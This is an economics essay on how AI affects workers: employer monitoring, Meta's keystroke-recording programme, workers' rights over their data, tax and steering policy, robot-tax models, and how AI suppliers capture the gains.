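Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on the paper, argues that AI could just as well move knowledge from firms to individuals. In a franchise, the local routines are already in the manual, while the skills that are hard to copy, such as marketing and managing suppliers, are at headquarters. A café owner who could get those skills from AI might not need the franchise. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well at an innovation challenge as teams without it. Online platforms such as Shopify already give small sellers logistics and payment tools that once required a large company. Generative AI has also spread quickly, and 40% of American adults under 65 were using it by late 2024. Goldfarb adds that this shift towards individuals depends on competition between AI developers, which open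 models would strengthen.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that headquarters' knowledge can also move outwards, but they expect the benefits of coordination to favour the centre wherever local decisions depend heavily on one another. That seems more accurate for a supermarket chain than for a lawyer or a plumber, whose clients have little to do with each other. Income may remain concentrated even where decisions spread out. Both sides discuss a prediction by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that there will be billion-dollar companies with one employee. To Goldfarb, such a company could represent radical decentralization, but it would pay only one salary.

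Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give other conditions that favour local control. People are still better at some physical and social tasks, and at rare cases on which there is little data. The law may require a human decision, or customers may want one, as with a judge or a therapist. Distance can also favour local control. A rover on Mars has to act on its own because signals from Earth take several minutes or more to arrive. But workers gain bargaining power only when a person, rather than a machine, has local control, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the conditions that keep a person in charge to cover a shrinking part of the economy as AI improves.

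### Training AI on employees

In April 2026 Meta told its US staff that it would record their keystrokes, mouse movements and clicks, and take occasional screenshots, to teach AI agents how people use computers. A company memo quoted in Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review it. Meta said it would not use the data in performance reviews, according to The Decoder's *Meta tracks US employees' clicks and keystrokes to train AI agents*.

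At first, Meta employees could not opt out of a programme that recorded their keystrokes. Some worried about their passwords and immigration documents, and others worried that they were training their replacements. *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) reports that after more than 1,500 employees signed a petition, Meta let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption. Meta suspended the programme only when an engineer discovered that people across the company could see the data, including private conversations. By September, more than 1,800 employees had signed, according to *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (Business Standard, 2026), which also reports that the programme would be optional if it returned. Meta has not said whether it trained any models on the data.

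Other developers pay for expertise. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that start-ups hire white-collar professionals to teach AI models to do their jobs. Paying is fairer than taking the knowledge for nothing, but individual deals are unlikely to cover what a profession loses. Suppose a developer needs 100 of a country's 100,000 tax accountants to teach its model. An accountant who refuses loses the fee without protecting the profession, because the developer can hire somebody else. The fee therefore only has to satisfy the 100 most willing accountants, however much the other 99,900 stand to lose.

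### Monitoring

Employers also collect data to control how people work. A pharmacist interviewed in *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (Bussewitz, 2026) treated patients with long-term illnesses such as diabetes, often through interpreters. Her employer tracked the number and length of her appointments, and managers told her to spend less time with patients. Knowing how long a patient needs is the kind of local knowledge Hayek had in mind, and the managers used the appointment data to override it. Acemoglu and colleagues report that at the call-centre company Teleperformance in Colombia, AI monitors staff through cameras in their homes and sends managers a screenshot if someone eats at the desk or looks at a phone.

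Acemoglu and colleagues argue that monitoring also reduces workers' share of profits, because managers who can enforce effort have less need to reward it. For example, suppose a worker gains $20 by slacking off and the boss notices one time in ten. The threat of dismissal deters slacking only if losing the job would cost the worker at least $200, so the employer has to make the job worth that much more than the worker's alternatives. If software catches half of all slacking, a $40 premium is enough. Output stays the same, but $160 moves from the worker to the owner.

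Monitoring can also help workers. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), a study of Amazon's warehouses, mentions research in which monitoring made women doing gig work feel safer.

### Amazon Flex and Empowerment Companion

Acemoglu and colleagues see Amazon Flex, the app Amazon uses to manage many of its delivery drivers, as a tool of central control. But its technology is probably close to that of Empowerment Companion, an assistant for cleaners that a start-up developed with a social enterprise employing people with disabilities. Empowerment Companion reads the work order, prompts the cleaner through the tasks, shows a video if, for example, a grease stain won't come out, and uses a camera to check the result against the contract. Like Flex, it both instructs and monitors the worker.

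In Shift Project's *Amazon Drives Low Wages* (2025), 60% of Amazon's drivers and warehouse workers reported that technology monitored their speed and performance, a far higher share than at UPS and FedEx. UPS drivers earn nearly $40 an hour after ten years, while Amazon drivers start lower and their pay does not rise with time. Monitoring may not be the cause of this gap, because UPS drivers have a union, while Amazon Flex drivers are independent contractors with no legal right to form one. Human Rights Watch studied seven platforms and found that all of them set pay without negotiation, but only Flex did so without using an opaque algorithm.

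The good intentions behind Empowerment Companion are a weak safeguard, since a new owner may not share them. Giving workers control over the tool is more durable. The National Domestic Workers Alliance, which represents nannies, cleaners and carers in the US, has built an AI assistant called Ask Aya that helps them prepare for conversations with employers. Domestic workers elected from the membership sit on its board and could stop the project, according to Bridgespan (2026). The Alliance's *How can I help?* reports that one in four users in an early trial negotiated better pay or benefits, although there is no comparison with workers who negotiated without the assistant. Unions can also pool their own knowledge. *AI on the Union Side* (Dillon, 2026) describes how the American utility workers' union is using AI to track grievances and planning a national database of contracts.

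### Rights over data and expertise

The law could give workers a say over the recording of their knowledge. In the café model, letting the manager refuse to be recorded keeps that knowledge from headquarters but gives up the benefits of coordination. Requiring headquarters to pay the manager for the recording would keep those benefits and give the manager a share.

Existing rights do neither very well. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people obtain a copy of their personal data and, in many cases, take it to another company. This could help a driver move a good record to a rival platform, but the first platform may keep its own copy. Copyright holders have been paid for some training data. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. But American employers normally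 own the copyright in what their staff write at work, so Schneider would receive the fee for licensing the engineers' repair reports.

Acemoglu and colleagues want new laws to give workers ownership of their expertise and creative output. They compare today with the early days of online music piracy, when the law lagged behind the technology and musicians bore the cost. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention, but don't endorse, data trusts, which manage data on behalf of the people it comes from. A trust that negotiated for all 100,000 accountants could demand a price that reflected the whole profession's loss, which no accountant could do alone.

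### Consultation and union contracts

Germany has one of the stronger consultation laws. Employers need the agreement of the works council, a body elected by employees, before introducing equipment that can monitor staff. If the two sides can't agree, an arbitration board decides. A German company with a works council could not have started a programme like Meta's simply by announcing it. Since February 2025, EU law has also banned most AI systems that infer employees' emotions. American workers have less protection, although Arria (2026) reports in *AI Is Turbocharging Bosses' Efforts to Spy on Their Workers* that state legislatures are trying to curb abuses.

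A union contract can go further. The three-year contract that ended the Hollywood writers' strike in 2023 barred studios from treating AI output as a writer's work or forcing writers to use AI. Studios also had to tell writers when material they were given came from AI. But the contract did not settle whether studios could train AI on old scripts, and the union only reserved the right to object. The contract therefore protected writers' credits and pay on current projects better than the knowledge in their past work. Other unions are still asking to be heard. In *Making AI Work for Labor* (Rodriguez, 2026), DC 37, which represents New York City employees, demands a say when employers adopt AI.

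Most of these arrangements are too new for good evidence of their effect on wages or jobs. They also don't cover many of the most closely monitored workers. In *Delivering Precarity* (2025), NELP, an American workers' rights group, recommends that Amazon treat Flex drivers as employees and stop managing them by opaque algorithms, but doubts that the company will do so without pressure.

### Who would benefit from stronger rights

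One objection to paying for training data is that most of the money would go to publishers, record companies and other owners of large collections. Even if AI companies split $10 billion a year equally among the roughly 170 million people who work in the United States, each would receive only about $59. Payment for data is therefore a poor substitute for wages, though it could matter more when a few hundred specialists bargain together over a tool that depends on them.

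Giving workers such rights could also slow down useful technology. If each of Schneider's engineers could have vetoed the use of old reports, clients might still be waiting longer for repairs. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, argues that technology affects jobs in ways too messy for governments to plan. This is a reason to be cautious about detailed rules on which tools to build, but it is a weaker objection to consultation, which leaves the decision to people who know the workplace.

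Acemoglu and colleagues warn against strict occupational licensing, which protects expertise by restricting who may do a job. Research generally finds that licences raise prices without reliably improving quality, and American doctors have long used them to keep nurse practitioners from doing work they are capable of. Acemoglu and colleagues want looser licensing so that AI can help more people do skilled work, but they also want workers to own their expertise. These aims are compatible only if ownership covers the recording of a person's work and does not stop newcomers from learning the trade.

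Timing may matter more than the exact form of the right. A union can threaten to withhold its members' knowledge only while the employer still needs it, so writers and engineers have more bargaining power before AI is trained on their knowledge than after. The New Republic's *Who Should Own the Robots?* argues that AI may eliminate jobs before the people in them see themselves as workers with common interests, and proposes making displaced workers part-owners of the machines. Employees can ask for such a share in exchange for their knowledge until the employer has finished recording it.

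## Why the market favours automation and how policy could steer it

Workers can usually bargain over a tool only after a developer has built it and their employer has decided to buy it. Steering acts earlier, by changing which tools are worth building and buying. Most advocates of steering believe that, without intervention, the market puts too much effort into automation and too little into tools that make workers more valuable. Acemoglu and colleagues agree, but they admit that nobody has authoritative estimates and call their own evidence anecdotal.

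### How much AI use is automation

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's Economic Index, which covers only that company's customers. It sorts samples of conversations with Claude models by how the user works with the model. It counts a conversation as automation if the user hands over a whole task ("translate this document") or only sends back corrections, and as augmentation if the user works through a task with Claude, asks it to check something or tries to learn.

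In the September 2025 edition, automation made up 77% of business uses through Anthropic's programming interface, which lets companies build Claude into their own software. On the chat website, Claude.ai, the figure was about 50%. The news site PPC Land reported that augmentation rose from 52% to 53% of Claude.ai conversations in the three months to February 2026.

Anthropic (2026) found that automation fell sharply in the programming-interface traffic over the same three months. PPC Land attributes this to how the Index classifies workflows, and other figures in the same edition do not suggest a retreat from automation. Programmers were moving from the chat website to Claude Code, a coding agent that breaks a job into many small requests, and the Index labels each request as a separate task. Automated sales outreach and automated trading at least doubled their shares of the interface traffic.

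The form of the product affects how much people delegate. In its June edition, Anthropic (2026) rated how much of the decision-making users left to Claude, on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher than the chat products, and about two-thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more when doing the same kind of work. A blog post typically took 13 exchanges in chat but one prompt in Claude Code. A gap remained when both products ran on the same class of model, so differences in model capability do not fully explain it.

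These categories describe conversations, though, so they don't show what happens to jobs. Automation includes both a translator who has Claude draft a document and spends the afternoon on a harder one, and a publisher who no longer hires translators. In a survey of about 9,700 Claude users for the June edition, the people who automated most were the most optimistic about their pay and their chances of finding a new job. This may be because they keep the time they save, or people who are already enthusiastic about AI may delegate more to it. The sample leans heavily towards programmers and managers, and over a third of respondents thought a junior colleague had more than a 60% chance of losing their job within a year.

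Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, similarly found few layoffs but less hiring. Faisal's *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (2026) reports that contractors, especially those abroad, felt the effects first, and notes that Anthropic chose the companies for their range, not as a representative sample. Automation and augmentation are both evident in Anthropic's own workforce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked, and junior posts made up a smaller share of technical hiring. But human attention had become the bottleneck, as even non-technical staff would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents produced. Hiring managers were also putting more weight on judgement.

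So automation is common, particularly where companies build AI into their own systems. That doesn't mean there is too much of it, because a tool that replaces people can still be worth more than it costs. An argument that the market automates too much has to explain why a tool could benefit the firm that buys it but leave society worse off.

### Automating to capture workers' rents

One such reason is rent, which made up $20,000 of each translator's $70,000 salary at the imaginary agency. Suppose a tool could do one translator's whole job equally well for $60,000 a year. If the agency buys it, the agency gains $10,000 and the translator loses $20,000. Together they are $10,000 worse off, because a $60,000 tool has replaced a person whose time was worth $50,000 elsewhere. If the translator had been earning $50,000 at the agency, it would not have bought the tool.

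Employers therefore have most to gain from automating jobs that carry rents, even with mediocre technology. Economists call the resulting loss of rents "rent dissipation". Acemoglu and colleagues cite research by Acemoglu and Restrepo suggesting that firms do aim automation at high-rent tasks, and that this lowers workers' earnings. Acemoglu and colleagues also expect managers in conflict with a union to automate partly to depend less on its members. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) similarly conclude in *Steering Technological Progress*, an early version of their theory of steering, that firms whose workers have market power choose innovations that make those workers easier to replace, even when production becomes less efficient.

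The translator could offer to stay for $59,000, which would leave both sides better off than the tool would. Workers do sometimes accept pay cuts to save their jobs. But some rents are hard to give up. If an employer pays a premium to deter slacking, for example, cutting the premium removes the deterrent. The translator also has no guarantee that the agency won't buy a cheaper tool next year.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) gives a different reason, which does not depend on rents. The workers a firm lays off are also customers, mostly of other firms. Suppose ten firms sell to the same public. Automating one job saves a firm $10, but the displaced worker's lost spending reduces the ten firms' profits by $30 in total, or $3 each. The firm that automates gains $7, and the other nine lose $27 between them. If all ten automate a job, each ends up $20 poorer. A tax on profits wouldn't change the decision,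 because the firm would still keep part of the $7, but a levy of more than $7 on each automated job would.

That argument holds only if the lost spending is not replaced. If displaced workers soon find other jobs, or owners spend the money they no longer pay in wages, other firms lose much less.

### Taxes on hiring and on machines

Governments also affect the choice through the tax code. Acemoglu and colleagues hold that the United States taxes firms that hire people much more heavily than firms that invest in algorithms to replace them. They rely on a 2020 study by Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, which combined the task model with US tax rates. According to the summary in *Automation and Taxation* (2021), the bias towards capital reduces the labour share by more than is efficient, because it leads firms to automate jobs that are only just worth automating. Tax reform could raise the share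 again.

American employers pay 7.65% of most wages in Social Security and Medicare taxes, and nothing comparable on software. Suppose a clerk would rather stay at home than work for less than $48,000, and a program does the same job for $50,000. The tax raises the cost of hiring the clerk to $51,672. The employer buys the program and saves $1,672, but the government loses $3,672 in revenue, so society is $2,000 worse off. The clerk's own taxes would widen the gap between the employer's cost and the clerk's take-home pay. The distortion is smaller where the tax lowers wages instead of employment, because hiring then costs the employer little more than it would without the tax.

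Under current law, the main way to reduce the tax system's bias towards automation is to change how wages are taxed. A federal law passed in 2025 lets firms deduct the full cost of most equipment from taxable profit in the year they buy it. Firms deduct wages in the same way, so the tax on profits now treats equipment and wages much alike, and the remaining difference comes largely from taxes on wages. Many firms also rent AI by the month and deduct the fee at once, as they always could, so slower deductions for equipment would do little directly about those subscriptions.

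### What developers choose to build

If employers prefer tools that replace people, developers will build them. Acemoglu and colleagues would expect the market to correct this in time if better tools were going unsold, but they see several obstacles. The leading AI firms' expertise and sales teams are focused on automation software for large companies. Start-ups build on those firms' platforms or hope to be bought by one of them, which is partly a matter for competition policy. An automation tool may be ready to sell now, while a tool that creates new work could take years to develop. Workers may also be unwilling to learn new skills or change their habits.

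The last cause Acemoglu and colleagues give is an ideology. AI researchers have aimed from the start to build machines that outthink people at every mental task, which in their view diverts effort from helping workers. This cause is the hardest to test, because a developer who pursues human-level AI out of conviction behaves much like one who expects it to sell best. They also mention two explanations that involve no market failure. Tools that keep human workers necessary may be less profitable, or firms may expect general AI to overtake such tools before they pay off. They doubt that these two explanations are sufficient, though their doubts about general AI look weaker now than in February 2026.

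### Which innovations deserve support

*Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2026) starts instead from a case with no market failure. In the basic version of its theory, competition leads firms to choose the technology that produces the most. It then considers which technology a planner who cares about how income is divided would choose. A planner who could move money between people at no cost would let firms maximize output and then redistribute the income. A planner who cannot move money at all can raise poor people's incomes only through the choice of technology.

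In the task model, which Korinek and Stiglitz also use, the level of automation that maximises output can be far above the level that maximises wages. With two units of capital per unit of labour, output is highest when machines do two-thirds of the tasks, and wages are highest when machines do just under one-third. Wages are 59% higher at the wage peak than at the output peak, but total output is 23% lower. A planner who cares about both would choose a level in between, and would automate less the more weight they gave to workers' welfare.

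Korinek's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, turns the theory into four questions about an innovation. Does it make workers more productive, or replace them? How much of the value it creates goes to labour? How much more will customers buy when the price falls? Are the affected workers well off or poor? The third question matters because workers who become faster can lose their jobs if demand doesn't grow enough, as electricians with a better cable stripper might. The 2021 paper adds that innovation in goods that poor households spend a lot on raises their real income even if their wages stay the same.

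Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that a planner who wants higher wages should usually prefer technology that improves machines to technology that speeds up workers. In a bakery with too few ovens, faster bakers only wait longer for an oven, but a faster oven makes it worth hiring another baker. This holds where capital and labour are hard to substitute for each other, which they consider the more realistic case, but not for a machine that can do the baker's job.

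Advocates of steering sometimes disagree about whether a particular tool helps workers. One of Korinek's examples of AI that does is a headset that guides less skilled people through complex tasks step by step. Acemoglu and colleagues use a very similar tool, the Aviation Maintenance Automator, as their example of one that makes mechanics' expertise worthless. Korinek's questions give weight to the low-paid person who gets a better job, while the definition of pro-worker AI gives weight to the expert whose knowledge loses its value. A grant committee would have to decide which of them to prioritise before it could score an application for such a tool.

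### A robot tax or a transfer

Korinek and Stiglitz (2025) apply the theory to a tax on robots. In their model, robots do exactly the same work as people, and output depends on capital K, labour L and the number of robots R. With capital and labour equally important, the formula is

Y = K^½ × (L + R)^½

Suppose K and L are both 100. Without robots, output is 100, of which workers and owners receive 50 each, so the wage is 0.5 per unit of labour. If robots then become available at 0.4 each, firms buy them until another unit of work, human or mechanical, adds only 0.4 to output, which happens at 56.25 robots. Output is then 125, of which 22.5 pays for the robots. The wage falls to 0.4, because no firm will pay a person more than a robot costs.

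| | No robots | Robots | Robot tax of 0.1 | Robots and a transfer of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' income | 50 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Owners' income | 50 | 62.5 | 50 | 52.5 |
| Total after paying for robots | 100 | 102.5 | 100 | 102.5 |

A tax of 0.1 per robot raises the cost of a robot to 0.5, which is what a person earned before. Firms stop buying robots, so the tax raises no money, wages recover and the gain of 2.5 disappears. A tax of 0.05 would bring wages back to 45 and leave total income at 101.7. Korinek and Stiglitz find that a planner who cared only about workers would choose the 0.1 tax, and that one who gave workers little enough weight would choose no tax.

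If the government can move money at no cost, a transfer is better than the tax. Owners have gained 12.5 and workers have lost 10, so any transfer between 10 and 12.5 leaves everyone at least as well off as before the robots. But real transfers cost money to administer, and the taxes that fund them can discourage work and investment. If a fifth of the money is wasted, owners have to give up their entire gain of 12.5 for workers to receive 10, and the transfer is no better than the tax. If more is wasted, the tax is the cheaper way to keep workers' incomes at 50. Steering is therefore worth more where social safety nets are inefficient.

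### Why the value of steering rises and then falls

The answer changes if the price of robots falls to 0.2 each. Wages then fall to 20, owners' income rises to 125 and total income reaches 145. A tax that restored wages would now reduce total income by 45 instead of 2.5. A transfer could cover the workers' loss of 30 from the owners' gain of 75, even if 60% of the money were wasted.

The robot tax in this example blocks the technology completely. Korinek and Stiglitz also consider smaller choices between technologies, and find that the value of steering first rises and then falls as labour loses its value. Suppose that giving a worker $1 through a government transfer costs everyone else $1.10, wasting 10 cents. A technology choice that moves $1 from profits to wages is then worth making if it reduces output by less than 10 cents. As wages fall, a government has to transfer more, and each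 further dollar tends to cause more waste, so steering becomes more valuable. But a tool that raises wages by a tenth moves less money when wages are low, which eventually makes steering less valuable.

As wages fall and redistribution becomes more wasteful, a tool that raises wages by a tenth replaces fewer transferred dollars but avoids more waste on each one. If the wage is $50,000 and each transferred dollar wastes 10 cents, the tool avoids $500 of waste. If the wage is $30,000 and the waste is 30 cents, it avoids $900. At $5,000 and 50 cents, it avoids only $250. The figures are illustrative, but they rise and then fall, as Korinek and Stiglitz derive, and past the peak the best policy relies increasingly on redistribution.

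They also expect the aim of steering to change. When work contributes little to output, it makes sense to choose technologies less for their effect on wages and more for their effect on people's lives. Jobs provide identity, company and purpose, which firms undervalue because no market prices them properly. Korinek therefore recommends steering AI towards complementing workers for now, while building other ways to distribute income, such as a universal payment that grows with non-labour income.

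That plan depends on a government continuing to make the payments, a weakness Brynjolfsson described in "The Turing Trap". In the 2021 paper, too, one reason to care about jobs is that large transfers to people who can no longer earn a living may be politically hard to sustain.

### Taxing automation in practice

South Korea's policy, which some call the first robot tax, actually concerned a tax credit for investment in automation. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review of the research, cites an evaluation suggesting that the policy could be a cost-effective way to create jobs, but also cites scholars who doubt that governments can define robot taxes clearly or administer them well. Theoretical results also differ. According to *Automation and Taxation*, a robot tax reduces inequality but lowers efficiency in one model, while in another it could increase capital per person and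 long-run growth.

The best time to start taxing AI may also be some way off. In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) model an economy with manual and cognitive workers, physical capital and AI. They find that a government should start taxing AI when cognitive workers start to consider switching to manual jobs, which could happen once AI can replace people across a wide range of cognitive tasks.

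A tax on automation is harder to define for AI than for factory robots. Both of the imaginary agency's tools could run on the same model, so a tax office could not tell them apart by looking at the software. It would have to judge how each customer used it, and firms would describe their purchases in whatever way avoided the tax. Taxing all AI avoids this problem but also discourages the tools that policy is meant to encourage.

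Cutting taxes on wages needs no such definition. It makes all workers cheaper relative to machines and leaves employers to decide where people are more useful. In 2021, Korinek and Stiglitz called this one of the most natural steps. But governments depend on the revenue and would have to raise it elsewhere, in ways that have their own effects on investment.

### Public purchasing, grants and prizes

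Governments can also steer the market as customers. Acemoglu and colleagues recommend beginning with health care and education, where the state pays for much of the work. In the United States, government insurance programmes paid 43% of the $4.9 trillion spent on health care in 2023, and public money covers 92% of spending on schools. Both sectors employ many trained people who make decisions about individual patients or pupils, and productivity in both has long grown slowly, so there is a lot for good tools to improve.

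Past programmes suggest that public money can spread a technology quickly. In 2009 Congress offered hospitals payments for adopting electronic health records and set penalties for those that did not. Less than ten years later, nearly all hospitals had them, up from about 10%. Subsidies begun in 1996 helped bring the internet to schools, and by 2021, 95% of public school classrooms had Wi-Fi. Unlike these programmes, pro-worker purchasing would require officials to judge how a technology would affect the value of people's skills.

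That judgement can be difficult even when the government is the buyer, the employer and part of the development team, as it is at the US patent office. Examiners there used to spend up to a full day searching thousands of documents for earlier inventions that resembled a new application. In 2021 the office began adding AI search tools, including one that finds documents about the same idea even if they use different words. By June 2024 almost 80% of examiners had used at least one of them. Acemoglu and colleagues tentatively call the tool pro-worker, because examiners can now make deeper comparisons, but they add that it may just save labour if it only helps examiners do the same work faster.

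Public buyers, like private ones, may favour automation. A health ministry under pressure to cut spending has good reason to prefer software that needs fewer nurses. Acemoglu and colleagues propose that governments set explicit goals for how AI should support staff, and change payment rules to match. Public insurance programmes could, for example, pay for care that nurse practitioners provide with the help of AI. They also want a team of AI experts inside the federal government to advise other agencies, because officials currently lack the knowledge to write such rules.

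Research grants are a weaker policy tool. The federal government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024, but companies now do most of the leading work. In 2020 industry hired nearly 70% of new American AI PhDs, up from 21% in 2004. Public money can probably do the most on questions that companies have little reason to study, such as how to design AI so that a person and a machine together do better than either alone. Korinek also proposes that agencies ask applicants how their research would affect different kinds of workers, although a scientist working on a general method may not know.

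Prizes reduce the need to pick a winner in advance. The US military research agency DARPA has used them to let competing teams try their own approaches to a set goal. A prize for pro-worker AI could reward the tool that most increases what an extra hour of a nurse's time achieves, and pay out only after a trial. Acemoglu and colleagues warn that this kind of competition produces many failures. China backs many rival firms in the industries it favours and most of them fail, which American politicians would probably not tolerate. Cash prizes carry less of that risk than subsidies because the losing teams bear their own costs.

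### Whether there is a market failure to correct

Critics doubt that governments should do any of this. AEI, drawing on Gans, argues that policymakers should first identify what the market gets wrong. The case for acting on pollution was clear because companies did not pay for the damage they caused. AEI finds it much less obvious which price is wrong with AI.

Advocates of steering automation can point to at least three possible reasons the market favours it too much. Employers who automate to capture rents ignore what workers lose, firms that lay off workers ignore the sales other firms lose when those workers spend less, and taxes on wages make people look more expensive to employ than they are. The evidence for these reasons is uneven. The tax difference is written into law, and correcting it would mostly remove an existing government influence on technology rather than add a new one.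 Research supports the rent argument, but much of it concerns industrial robots and older software. The lost-sales argument is so far mainly theoretical.

In Korinek and Stiglitz's theory, steering technology can be justified even without a market failure. If competitive markets lead to an unequal outcome and transfers waste money, choosing a slightly less productive technology can be the cheaper way to help workers. A critic can reply that steering is also wasteful, because officials make mistakes and companies lobby to have their own products labelled pro-worker. The choice depends on whether steering wastes less than transfers do, and neither side has measured the waste from steering.

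AEI also objects that nobody can predict a technology's effects. Cash machines seemed certain to replace bank tellers, but they made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and moved tellers into customer service. Spreadsheets created careers in financial analysis, and satellite navigation made ride-hailing possible. If officials had tried to protect tellers or map-readers, they might have blocked the new jobs. AEI adds that companies know more about technologies and markets than planners do. Companies do know more about their own costs and customers, but this gives them no particular insight into wages elsewhere in the economy and no reason to care about them.

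The history of cash machines is a good argument against trying to classify every tool, and the disagreement over step-by-step headsets strengthens it. But some policies need less foresight than others. Cutting taxes on wages requires no forecast. Prizes reward results that judges can measure. Purchasing and grants involve some guesswork, though an agency can start with a trial and stop if staff lose out. A tax on labour-replacing AI requires the most foresight, because officials would have to decide in advance which software replaces people.

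AEI would prefer governments to spend on education and training, protect competition and strengthen safety nets. It expects higher productivity to raise wages eventually. In the robot model, however, productivity rises and wages fall by a fifth. Wages do not recover when owners reinvest their profits, because firms use the extra capital only to buy more robots, and the wage stays at the cost of a robot. Cash machines, by contrast, left tellers with work that a machine could not do. AEI's expectation therefore depends on AI leaving people enough work that it cannot do, which is also an assumption about the effects of a technology.

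## How AI suppliers capture the gains and what competition can do

In the robot example, suppliers sold robots at cost, so the gains went to the firms that bought them. An AI supplier can charge more than cost and take part of the gain. At the imaginary translation agency, the licence fee was initially 30 cents for every dollar saved on wages, and rose to 90 cents when the supplier tripled the fee.

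### Where a saved dollar goes

Suppose the supplier charges 30 cents and developed the AI model itself. Competition makes the agency pass 20 cents to clients, which leaves it with 50. The developer pays for computing out of its 30 cents. Sacra, a research company, reports that Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or 58% of its revenue. At that rate, 17 of the developer's 30 cents go to the cloud company that runs the data centres. If the cloud company spends 10 of those 17 cents on chips, the dollar divides as follows.

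| Recipient | Cents | What decides the share |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | 20 | How many rival agencies have the same tool |
| Agency | 50 | Whether it offers something its rivals can't |
| Model developer | 13 | How easily the agency could switch to another model |
| Cloud company | 7 | How scarce computing capacity is |
| Chip maker | 10 | Whether other chips would do the job |

Only the 58% comes from real accounts, and it includes the cost of developing new models as well as running existing ones.

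These shares are of revenue, and profit is divided differently. Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) puts Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes share-based pay and charitable donations, at 15%. NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, had operating income of $77.5 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in the three months to 25 October, a margin of 67%. At those rates, the developer earns 4.5 cents of operating profit on its 30 cents of revenue, while the chip maker earns almost 7 cents on its 10.

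The largest profits go to whichever part of the AI supply chain is hardest to replace, which in 2026 was computing. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% between the second and third quarters, but the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. Part of the change came from a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. The adjusted margin, which had been 19%, also fell, mainly because Anthropic had to buy expensive computing capacity at short notice.

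Who bears the risk of weak demand depends on the contracts. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) counts $630 billion of infrastructure contracts, 70% of which Anthropic cannot cancel, but its customers can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). If demand disappoints, the cloud companies still have a claim to most of their money, and Anthropic's shareholders take the loss.

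### The AI market in 2026

Large companies buy most of their AI models from three developers. In *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, a survey by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI received about 56% of spending on models. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* adds that the 100 executives surveyed expected OpenAI to have 53% in 2026, and Anthropic and Google 18% each. Menlo Ventures' *Change in Enterprise LLM API Market Share* instead put Anthropic first in mid-2025, with 32% of usage, ahead of OpenAI with 25% and Google with 20%. Spending and usage are different measures, but each investment firm also put one of its own investments first.

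The market is concentrated by either set of figures. Competition authorities often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding the squares. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market with a total above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The total is at least 3,457 using the executives' forecast and about 2,100 using Menlo's figures.

Even so, customers do switch. OpenAI's share of usage halved in a year and a half in Menlo's figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth partly to a period when its models did less well against rivals' in practice. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is only 3.5% of the quarter's revenue, so price competition had not yet cost the company much.

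New developers need a lot of money, and their suppliers may also be their rivals. Anthropic raised $65 billion in one funding round in May 2026. It rents computing from SpaceX's xAI division, a direct competitor, and either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) estimates that an emergency move would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. Amazon and Google both sell computing to Anthropic and own shares in it. Amazon recorded a gain of $12.3 billion in one quarter, mainly on those shares, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. NVIDIA has agreed to buy Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

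Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have 12% of business use, according to *Enterprise LLM API market share by usage (leading providers)* from the newsletter 42neurons. But they can limit prices even when few companies use them. Suppose a company needs 100 contracts reviewed and each mistake costs $20 to fix. A closed model makes 5 mistakes, and an open model makes 10 and costs $30 to run. The company will pay up to $130 for the closed model. If the next open model costs the same to run but makes only 6 mistakes, the company will pay at most $50 for the closed one. This pressure affects model developers but not cloud companies or chip makers, because open models also need computing.

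### When AI is an import

Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, treat AI as an imported input, like oil. A foreign supplier sets the price, and its profits leave the country. They suggest this is also a fair approximation for a country that has its own AI companies but whose people receive little of the profits.

In their main model, one sector consists of competing firms that can replace their less skilled workers with AI. Each firm adopts it completely or not at all. The displaced workers crowd into the rest of the economy, where their wages fall. The supplier can charge each firm a usage fee for each unit of work and an access fee for using AI at all. Real suppliers charge in similar ways. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by the token, a small chunk of text, and a smaller part comes from subscriptions, according to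 MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

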